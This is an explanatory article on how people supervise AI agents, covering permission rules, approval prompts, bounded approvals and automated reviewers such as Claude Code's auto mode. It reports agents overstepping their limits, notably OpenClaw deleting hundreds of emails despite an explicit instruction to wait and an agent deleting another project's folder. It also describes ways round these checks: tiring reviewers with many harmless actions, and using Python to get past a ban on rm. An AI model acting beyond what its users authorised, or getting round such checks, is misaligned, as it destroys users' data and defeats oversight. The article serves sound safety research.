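Setting rules in advance is difficult because users have to decide before they know what the agent will propose. Suppose a traveler wants an agent to book a $35 ride to the airport, but not to buy $12 travel insurance or a $25 lounge pass. "Never spend money" would block the ride, and "always allow spending" would let the agent buy all three. A $30 limit would block the ride but allow the insurance and the lounge pass. A working rule would have to depend on what the traveler had asked for, which is much harder to write down than an amount.

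### An experiment with three kinds of supervision

The three purchases come from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which tested whether people's own rules protect them better than prompts do. In August 2026, Ting Yan recruited American adults online, excluding anyone who worked in the software industry, and analyzed results from 113 of them. All 113 supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of what the user had asked for, and seven were overreach.

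One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the user. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

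| | Asked about every action (34 people) | Model passed on some actions (44 people) | Set their own rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that had to answer every prompt (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

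Participants rarely used the rules to decide in advance what the assistant could do. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Nearly half of the participants chose "ask" in all four categories. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, users approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

Some of this reluctance was sensible. The deletion category covered throwing away a promotional email and a duplicate itinerary, which were part of the task, but also permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which wasn't. Neither "allow" nor "never" would have handled all three correctly. But the task didn't require any private information, so "never" would have stopped the assistant from reading bank transactions and private messages without interfering with its work. Only ten of the 35 people chose it, though they couldn't have known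 in advance that it wouldn't interfere.

Even people with firm views often avoided setting a firm rule. Before the day began, everyone said how the assistant should handle two examples from each category. In 22 cases, someone in the group that set rules answered "never" to both examples or wanted the assistant to go ahead automatically in both. They set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

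The table shows how often each group approved each overreach action when the assistant asked for permission.

| Overreach action | Asked about every action | Model passed on some actions | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
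| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

All three groups were most willing to approve the phone call and least willing to approve the public post. But people who had set rules were more willing than the others to approve each action on the list.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who chose "never" didn't see the prompts in that category, which left the more permissive participants to answer them. But that can't fully explain the difference, because even with the automatic blocks included, 60% of overreach went ahead under people's own rules, compared with 40% when they answered every prompt. Perhaps people who have set rules feel they have already dealt with the risk and relax when a prompt appears, though the experiment can't test this.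 Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so those with the weakest protection were unaware that it was weaker.

Participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had earlier said the assistant should never do. The wording may have played a part. The earlier question about private messages included the detail that the user hadn't asked the assistant to touch them, but the prompt described the action only as "Read your private messages", so people had to remember for themselves that this wasn't part of the task.

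The simulation took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages, so participants had nothing at stake. Yan also decided what counted as overreach. Nineteen of the 35 people who set rules joined after random assignment had ended. They don't explain the result, because the gap was larger (25 points) among the 94 people who took part before then.

The experiment provides little evidence about automated review, because the model could only allow an action or pass it to the user, not block it. It passed on all seven overreach actions and spared people eight routine prompts, but these people blocked no more overreach than those who answered all 18 prompts. A day of 18 actions is probably too short for approval fatigue to matter much. It is also too short for rules to save much time, since people set them once but would benefit from them every day.

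### What developers allow

Developers who use coding agents are much more willing to choose "allow". In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs code.

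Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone with a rule had written a very broad one. In the second, about half of them had, or 24% of all active users. Either way, a large minority of active users had given the agent almost unlimited permission to run commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

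Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These are very different decisions, since "don't ask again" might cover only a harmless command. A more informative figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, although a few heavy users could account for many of them. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for its automated reviewer, but they come from people's own work, so they are more realistic than results from a simulation.

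Participants in Yan's experiment chose "allow" for only 7% of their rules. They weren't developers, and their categories included spending money and reading private messages, so their choices aren't directly comparable to developers' choices. But a developer may face hundreds of prompts a day, and "ask" becomes less attractive with each one.

A rule for Python can allow more than it appears to. After approving `python report.py` for the tenth time, a developer using Claude Code might add the rule `Bash(python:*)`. "Bash" is the tool that runs shell commands, and the star stands for anything. The rule allows any command that starts with "python", including one that runs a script that erases a folder.

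Python can also get around other rules. If the developer has forbidden the deletion command `rm`, one line of Python can still delete the same files, because the ban doesn't apply to a command that doesn't contain `rm`. The University of Vermont similarly warns Claude Code users that the agent can reach a file through its built-in file tools or through a program it starts from the shell, and that a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other.

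Anthropic considers interpreter rules essentially the same as allowing any command. Claude Code therefore ignores them while the automated reviewer is on, but keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. The broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to ignore will inevitably be incomplete, because there are so many ways to run arbitrary code.

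Many users write these rules for convenience, and a narrower rule would often be a nuisance. Someone who allows only `python report.py` will see another prompt as soon as the agent writes a second script. The narrow rule isn't completely safe either, since the agent may be able to change `report.py`.

### Predicting what a user would choose

If people struggle to write good rules, software could try to infer their preferences from earlier answers. Android already does this crudely. It asks the user the first time an app requests access to something sensitive, such as their location, and applies the answer to the app's later requests for the same access.

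*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* measured how well this works. Its 131 participants, few of whom seem to have had a technical background, used phones with a modified version of Android for about a month in early 2016. Around once a day, the phone asked whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. They gave 4,224 answers and would have denied 60% of the requests.

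The median participant's first answer about a given app and permission matched their later answers about 85% of the time. The researchers called 53% of participants "Defaulters" because they allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything. Their first answer matched later ones 93% of the time. The other 47%, the "Contextuals", considered circumstances such as whether the app was visible, and their first answer matched later ones only 64% of the time.

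The researchers then trained a model to predict each person's answers from their previous ones, other people's answers and the circumstances of the request. After 12 prompts, the model was right 96.8% of the time for the median participant. It was almost perfect for Defaulters and least accurate for Contextuals, who consider each request on its merits. For Contextuals, it made 43% fewer errors than Android's method but would still be wrong about one time in five.

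These participants' answers didn't affect the phone, so they lost nothing by saying no. When Bonné and colleagues studied real permission requests, where a denial could stop a feature from working, people allowed 84% of them. The requests were different, but a model trained on refusals that had no consequences may still block more than people want in practice.

Wu and colleagues tried a similar approach for AI agents, using answers from the people they had asked to imagine training a personal assistant. For each data item, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a one-time yes or no, after which the assistant would ask again.

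Participants in Wu and colleagues' study chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11%, so nearly half of their answers were standing rules. In Yan's experiment, only 19% of rules settled the matter in advance. One likely reason is that narrow commitments are easier to make. Wu and colleagues asked about a single piece of data for a specific task, whereas Yan asked about everything an assistant might ever delete or publish.

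The choices depended heavily on the type of request and the data involved. Participants chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment requests but only 22% of financial ones. Even among travel requests, they chose it for 44% of those involving a calendar and 18% of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant would have looked for passport scans and visas. Older people chose "always share" less often, and people who were familiar with AI shared more.

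When participants wrongly believed that a task required a piece of data, they chose "always share," a standing permission, 30% of the time.

To predict people's choices, Wu and colleagues gave a language model each person's earlier decisions and some background, such as their age and how much they valued privacy. They also gave it the likely choices of people with similar histories. The system's predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% without any of the person's earlier decisions and 77.7% with decisions from one to four tasks.

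People had allowed sharing in 69% of the test decisions, so a system that always guessed "share" would have been right 69% of the time. The full system was clearly more accurate than that, but the version without any history was slightly less accurate.

The system would have shared 15% of the data that people wanted to withhold and withheld 15% of what they wanted to share. It was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals but only 59% of the time about payment details, mostly because it withheld them when the user would have shared them. For one participant, whose willingness to share varied widely between areas of life, it was right 49% of the time.

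Wu and colleagues suggest letting the system decide only when it is confident and having it ask the user otherwise. At a strict threshold, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it made only 26% of the decisions. The test also excluded every answer in which people had asked to decide again next time. Those are probably the hardest cases to predict, and "ask" was by far the most common choice in Yan's experiment.

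Another limit is that the system learns what people choose, including their mistakes, and better predictions wouldn't change that. If someone has often shared passport details because they wrongly thought a booking required them, an assistant that predicted their choices perfectly would keep sharing those details.

### Approvals with a boundary

An ordinary "always allow" usually covers a whole tool. Suppose an agent needs approval to search a folder of sales documents for a price list, and the user clicks "always allow" to avoid another prompt. The agent can then search every folder the tool can reach, including the one with the user's tax returns.

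Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe a system called ConLeash that reuses an approval only within a boundary. It describes each action by four properties: where the agent gets the data, where it sends the result, how sensitive the data is, and what effect the action has, such as reading or deleting. In the paper's notation, an action is φ = ⟨source, destination, sensitivity, effects⟩. If the user has approved a boundary φ′, ConLeash allows a later action without asking when

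φ ⊑ φ′

which means that the action goes no further than the boundary on any of the four properties. The user who approved searches of the sales folder would see no more prompts for that folder, but would see one if the agent tried to search the whole home folder. They could then widen the boundary or refuse.

Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with ordinary prompts in a study of 16 people recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Nine used AI agents at least daily. Thirteen said they sometimes clicked "always allow" just to make prompts go away. Each person did three tasks with each system, and in some tasks the agent went too far. In one, it emailed a project update to a client as requested and then tried to send confidential revenue figures to outsiders.

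With ordinary prompts, participants chose "always allow" in 13.3% of their decisions. With ConLeash, they chose a bounded version of "always allow" in 46.3%, and the boundaries they approved covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, which then required no prompt. People seem more willing to commit to a rule when they can see its limits, which fits the contrast between Yan's results and those of Wu and colleagues.

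But when an agent tries to act outside the boundary, the user only gets another prompt. Li and colleagues count how often people used bounded approvals, but not how often they refused an agent that had gone too far. In Yan's experiment, the people who had set their own rules approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, so a well-timed prompt may not be enough to stop overreach. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, but they compared it with a basic alternative, and one of ConLeash's developers moderated the session.

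Boundaries could matter a lot in real work. Li and colleagues also examined 50 sessions in which six developers used a coding assistant, and counted 291 of 1,435 actions as going beyond what the developer had previously authorized. A standing approval for the whole tool would have let all 291 through, while ConLeash flagged 278. In one case, an agent working on one project deleted another project's folder. However, the team used its own definition of a boundary, and the developers might gladly have approved many of the 291 actions.

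### Instructions and enforced rules

A user can also tell an agent what not to do. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on.

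The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent running out of room for text replaces earlier material with a shorter summary. Her instruction got lost in the process. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success had made her overconfident. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, asks what hope other people have if a safety director at Meta has trouble with an agent.

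Yue's instruction was only part of the text that the model read, though it sounded like a standing "ask" rule. Nothing outside the model checked whether she had approved a deletion. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code also distinguishes written instructions, which influence what the model tries to do, from permission rules, which the program running the model enforces. If Yue's email connection had required her approval for each deletion, the agent couldn't have deleted anything on its own, even if it had lost her instruction.

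Afterward, the agent apologized and told Yue that it had saved her instruction to its memory as a "hard rule". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, text in OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction. That makes the agent less likely to lose the instruction, but the model still has to follow it. Readers mentioned in the article pointed out that OpenClaw's software recognizes a plain "stop" message, but Yue had used different words both times she told the agent to stop.

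ConLeash is designed to be as convenient as an instruction and as reliable as an enforced rule. The user writes a limit in ordinary language, such as never to send a certain tax form to anyone, and a language model translates it into a formal rule that a separate program applies to every action. The 16 participants wrote 48 of these limits, and ConLeash enforced 45. The other three, including "don't touch my photos", were too vague to translate.

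Some limits are clear to a person but depend on information the software doesn't have. In a separate test on artificial cases, ConLeash couldn't enforce a ban on adding external attendees to calendar events because it couldn't identify which email addresses belonged to outsiders.

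## Better prompts, fewer prompts and automated review

Rules written in advance don't cover every action, so someone has to judge the rest as they come up. To improve those judgments, a designer can change the prompt so that people read it, show fewer prompts so that each gets more attention, or have a model make the judgments instead.

### Making people look at the right line

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested dialogs that draw people's eyes to the most important line. They paid Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to try three browser games. The third game's site, which the researchers secretly ran, seemed to need a Microsoft plug-in called Silverlight, and 2,277 people reached what looked like a Windows dialog asking whether to install it. The dialog named the publisher as Microsoft for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for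 others.

| Treatment of the important line | Installed from "Microsoft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" and couldn't identify the name later | Noticed a change after many repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 61% | 51% | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 65% | 39% | 32% | 15% |
| Moving highlight, then a wait | 60% | 31% | 15% | 59% |
| User must swipe the mouse across it | 56% | 36% | 26% | 58% |
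| User must retype it | 60% | 32% | 8% | 73% |

With the plain dialog, people installed the fake plug-in about as often as the real one. The other designs cut installations of the fake by a third to a half, and people still installed the real plug-in nearly as often as with the plain dialog.

Retyping the name almost guaranteed that people had read it, yet 31 of 96 still installed the fake, and 23 of those 31 could later pick the odd name from a list. In pilot tests, people who installed the fake often said they felt safe because they had anti-virus software. Making people read a prompt can't correct the folk model they use to interpret it.

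Some of these designs also put people off harmless requests. In a second experiment, 573 people playing a game saw a prompt requesting permission either to store a cookie or to access every file on the computer. Adding a moving highlight and a ten-second delay cut approvals of the dangerous request from 51% to 19%, but it also cut approvals of the cookie from 57% to 24%, so people were no better at telling the two apart. Each group with the delay had fewer than 40 people, so the figures are rough.

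The last column of the table comes from a third experiment, in which 872 people dismissed the same dialog repeatedly. After about two and a half minutes, the important line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The yellow text had worked well on people who saw it once, but after many repetitions it did no better than a plain dialog.

In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment and added groups who had seen the dialog only a few times. With the plain dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third after more repetition. The extra repetition made no difference with the two designs that forced people to interact with the text.

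That is the best evidence that a prompt can withstand habituation, but it covers minutes rather than months, and the dialogs in the repetition experiments had nothing to do with security. The designs also slow users down. Swiping took a median of 37 seconds the first time and less than five after practice, when it still added three or four seconds to each dialog. For a developer who answers 12,500 prompts a year, that would add 10 to 14 hours a year.

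An agent's designer would also have to know which line of a prompt matters. In a prompt to send an email, it might be the recipient or the attachment. In a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, no line shows the danger, and a user could retype the whole command without learning what the script does.

Changing a warning's appearance takes none of the user's time. For a three-week field test, Vance and colleagues prepared 16 versions, half of them animated, and switched to a new set of four every four days. This reduced the decline in students' caution by about two thirds. But an agent's maker would have to keep producing new versions, and users might find it harder to tell real prompts from fake ones if the real ones kept changing.

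### Steering people toward the safe answer

Google redesigned the warning that Chrome shows when it can't verify a site's identity. *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, describes the aim as helping users make informed decisions or, failing that, guiding confused users to safety.

The researchers wanted users to understand the warnings and to obey them, and they considered understanding more important. Comprehension stayed lower than they wanted for every text they tested, according to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*. They did get more users to obey the warnings through "opinionated design", which makes the safe choice visually attractive and the unsafe one unattractive.

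In Felt's slides on the field test, 30.9% of users turned back at the old warning, 32.1% at a first redesign and 58.3% at the final version. Each figure comes from more than 4,000 observations, so chance can't explain the 27-point gain. Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success* reports that the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62% after Google released the new warning to everyone. So the effect also appeared in ordinary use, though these figures don't follow the same people over months or years.

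Steering works for this warning because turning back is usually reasonable. Most of an agent's prompts, however, concern harmless actions that the user wants. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and a new design makes people refuse 27 more prompts in every 100, regardless of their content. Out of 1,000 prompts, they would refuse about 270 more harmless actions, while their chance of stopping the dangerous one would rise by only 27 percentage points. A product could steer people only when an action looks suspicious, as HAT-Lab's alert did, but the prompt would then depend on an automated reviewer to judge which actions are suspicious.

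### Asking less often

Websites' requests to send notifications are a good candidate for removal. They made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome, and users granted only 10% of them on desktop computers and 21% on Android (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021, *Shhh...be quiet!*).

Chrome therefore tested a less intrusive prompt. It appeared if a site was among the 5% whose requests users granted least often, if a user had denied three requests in a row within 28 days, or if a user had chosen it in the settings. Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024) report in *Don't Interrupt Me* that the average rate of denials fell by 30% and the average rate of grants by only 5%. Most of the interruptions it removed had been useless to users. The researchers then replaced the fixed triggers with a machine learning model, run on the user's device, to decide when to quiet a request.

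Agents' approval prompts are harder to quiet than Chrome's notification requests. Chrome can use other users' responses to identify sites whose requests are unwelcome, but an agent often writes a command nobody has seen before. A user who ignores a quiet notification request loses little, because the only result is that the site can't send notifications. If an agent doesn't ask about a command, it must either run it or skip it, and someone has to decide which.

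Other designs get permission from something the user does anyway. In 2012, Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed "user-driven access control", in which the operating system supplies buttons for apps to place on the screen. When someone presses the camera button in a messaging app, the press gives the app permission to take a picture. No dialog appears, and an app can't use the camera when nobody has pressed the button. Firefox uses a looser version of this idea. A website can ask for notification permission only within five seconds of the user interacting with the page, as Harbach explains in a separate paper.

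This works for some of what people hand to an agent. Someone who attaches one bank statement to a request has given access to only that file, without having to answer a prompt they might misread. But people use agents to avoid pressing the buttons themselves. When an agent opens the eleventh hotel page or picks a file by itself, the user has done nothing that could serve as permission. And if the agent controls the screen, it might press the camera button itself, so the system would need to tell the agent's clicks from the user's.

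### Reviewing plans and choosing checkpoints

A user can also review a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more, but the choices on the screen could also explain the difference.

According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, users can approve a plan and leave the rest to an automated reviewer, approve it and check each edit themselves, or answer "No, keep planning" and say what to change. Someone who only wants to change a file name can use the last answer, which would presumably appear in the statistics as a rejection. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to spend time on one. To measure how carefully users check plans, an experimenter would have to plant a harmful step in some of them and count how many users object to it.

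Plans still have advantages. Users review a plan at a natural pause and can judge it against what they want done, and one answer replaces dozens of separate ones. In Claude Code, the agent also explores the project's files before it writes the plan, so the user has a chance to see whether anything in those files has led it away from the task. But approving a plan can't protect against what the agent reads later, and a plan to "run the setup script" gives the user no more information about the script than an ordinary prompt does.

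A checkpoint makes the agent ask for approval at a chosen point in the task. A Claude Code user can write an "ask" rule for `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository, and the agent will stop there even when an automated reviewer handles everything else. This suits someone who doesn't care about individual edits but wants to see whatever leaves the computer. Like a ban on `rm`, the rule matches the command as written, so it may miss another command with the same effect.

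Users can also set a checkpoint in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The automated reviewer then blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction. But it rereads the conversation for each decision, so it can lose the restriction if compaction removes the message, much as OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction not to delete her emails. Anthropic advises users who want a guarantee to write a rule.

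### Attention as a limited budget

Designers who want to reduce prompts need some idea of how many a person can handle. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches everything at first and becomes less reliable with each prompt beyond a limit. The chance that this person catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here, ℓ is the number of prompts so far, C is the number a person can answer with full attention, s is how much reliability drops with each prompt beyond C, and r_min is the minimum reliability. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th prompt, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

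Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, four of them dangerous and spread evenly among the rest. A person who reviews all 100 has an average reliability of 0.556 and misses 1.8 of the four on average. If a filter sends the person only 30 actions, including three of the dangerous ones, average reliability rises to 0.99 and expected misses fall to 1.0, nearly all from the dangerous action the filter let through. If the filter found only two of the four, expected misses would be 2.0, which is worse than having the person review everything.

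Turan ran a similar calculation on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. A language model scored the ambiguous ones for risk. With C at 25, sending every action to the person let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of actions to the person and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With C at 50, the best policy sent 72%.

No real people reviewed the actions, and Turan says that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The model also leaves out recovery after rest, although Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovers overnight. Its most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 other prompts.

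With those two rates, someone who reviews all 100 actions misses about 3.6 of the four, and someone who reviews only the selected 30 misses about 3.5. Rationing prompts helps a great deal if people start out reliable, but hardly at all if they start out at 17%. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, fewer prompts would save users time without making them much safer, unless the prompts also became easier to judge.

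Turan also models an attack in which someone makes an agent propose many harmless actions to tire the reviewer before a harmful one arrives. In the simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack using 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. When the system sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

### How an automated reviewer decides

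Claude Code's auto mode takes most of these decisions away from the user. If an action matches one of the user's rules, auto mode usually applies that rule. The agent can mostly read files, and edit those in the project folder, without review, so the "reading is safer than writing" rule is built into the product. However, auto mode prompts the user before the first read outside that folder. Most other actions go to the automated reviewer.

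The reviewer receives mainly the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic strips out the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of web pages and files, which could contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans incoming content for planted instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

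Each proposed action first goes through a quick yes-or-no check with instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If that check flags the action, the model reasons about it at more length before deciding whether to block it.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Real cases of overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With the longer second check | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more overreach through. Anthropic accepted this because constant false alarms would make the agent hard to use. A cautious user might prefer more false alarms and less overreach.

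The reviewer must also determine what the user has authorized. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project), the reviewer should block the agent from deleting the copies that colleagues share. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as authorization for the action.

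When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task, and the user can approve the blocked action from a list. Users can also approve it in conversation, but they have to be specific. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" isn't enough to permit a command that overwrites shared history, because it doesn't name the branch. The approval normally covers one action, whereas a tired user's "always allow" might cover thousands. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, ordinary prompts return.

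### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic compared automated with manual approval in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company analyze their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent had done, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live company database.

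Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved harm at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The rate was also lower with automated review at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence is valuable because, unlike the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it involves people's own projects and real damage. But nobody assigned the users to a mode. Automated review was still optional for most of them, and those who turned it on may have had different skills or given the agent less sensitive work.

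The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automated ones. At rates of 6.3% and 2.4%, about six manual sessions and seven automated ones would be harmful, and the advantage would disappear. If the system flagged manual sessions more often, the true advantage would be larger. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind or how many sessions it compared.

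The scoring adds more uncertainty, since the model that does it could miss the same kinds of harm as the automated reviewer. The comparison also may not isolate human judgment. Many Claude Code users have rules that approve whole classes of commands, so some of the harm in "manual" sessions may have come from actions that never produced a prompt.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

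Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automated review. This is only weak evidence that the reviewer helped, because an average of just 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The difference was clearer for OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. With full access, 19.03% of attempts succeeded, compared with 5.83% with its automated reviewer, a reduction of more than two thirds. OpenAI has released a new version of its reviewer since the test.

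On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic says its published safety data are specific to Claude Code. A reviewer that recognizes when an agent is about to delete a database may be worse at judging whether the agent should send a passport number to a small travel agency. An email to a relative also can't be undone by restoring an earlier version, as changes to files in a programming project usually can.

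### Whether people should keep the decision

Reasonable reviewers disagree about risk, which is one reason to keep people involved. Turan had three reviewers classify the 125 actions as safe, in need of approval or too dangerous to allow. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and a "cautious" one called 45 safe. A reviewer with one fixed standard would therefore be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

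The three reviewers were language models playing roles, so people may agree with each other more or less than the models did. If people do disagree, a product can let each user choose how cautious the reviewer should be, without asking about every action. People's individual answers can also be a poor guide to their own standards. For example, the phone users studied by Wijesekera and colleagues answered inconsistently.

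A stronger argument is that only users know what they meant. Anthropic's own data support this, because most of the cases the automated reviewer missed were errors about whether the user had consented to an action rather than whether the action was dangerous.

This knowledge protects people only if they use it when a prompt appears, as defenders of automated review can point out. Ting Yan's experiment suggests they sometimes do. When they had to answer every prompt, people without a software background blocked most of the actions they hadn't requested. They did far better than the paid testers did with dangerous commands. The tasks were different, but ordinary people could probably answer "Did you want travel insurance?" more reliably than "Allow this command?" An automated reviewer could judge the technical danger itself and ask the user only when the user's wishes are unclear. Auto mode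 does this only in part, since it usually notifies the user after blocking an action, and an action it wrongly classifies as authorized runs without a prompt.

People may also object that a reviewer they can't inspect takes away their control. When Claude Code blocks an action, it usually shows only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". After a set number of blocks, it goes back to asking the user for approval, and the user can't change that number. Users can see when an action is blocked, but they get no notice when one is wrongly allowed.

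Manual prompts, however, offer less control than they seem to. A person who can't tell what a command will do has little say over it, and in Yan's experiment people with weaker protection felt just as much in control. Claude Code users can also print the automated reviewer's default rules, add their own bans and checkpoints, or return to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That makes sense for someone who understands the system and will read each command, but it would be a poor safeguard for a user who approves as readily as the paid testers did.

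Turan argues that handing decisions to a machine should require the user's consent, cover only chosen categories of action and be easy to reverse. Claude Code users can switch back from automated review with a key press, but their consent is less clear when it is the default. Anthropic shows new users a notice and lets people who had already chosen another mode keep it. Users who stay in manual mode may also see the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" when asked to approve a command. Someone who is tired of prompts can choose it as thoughtlessly as "always allow".
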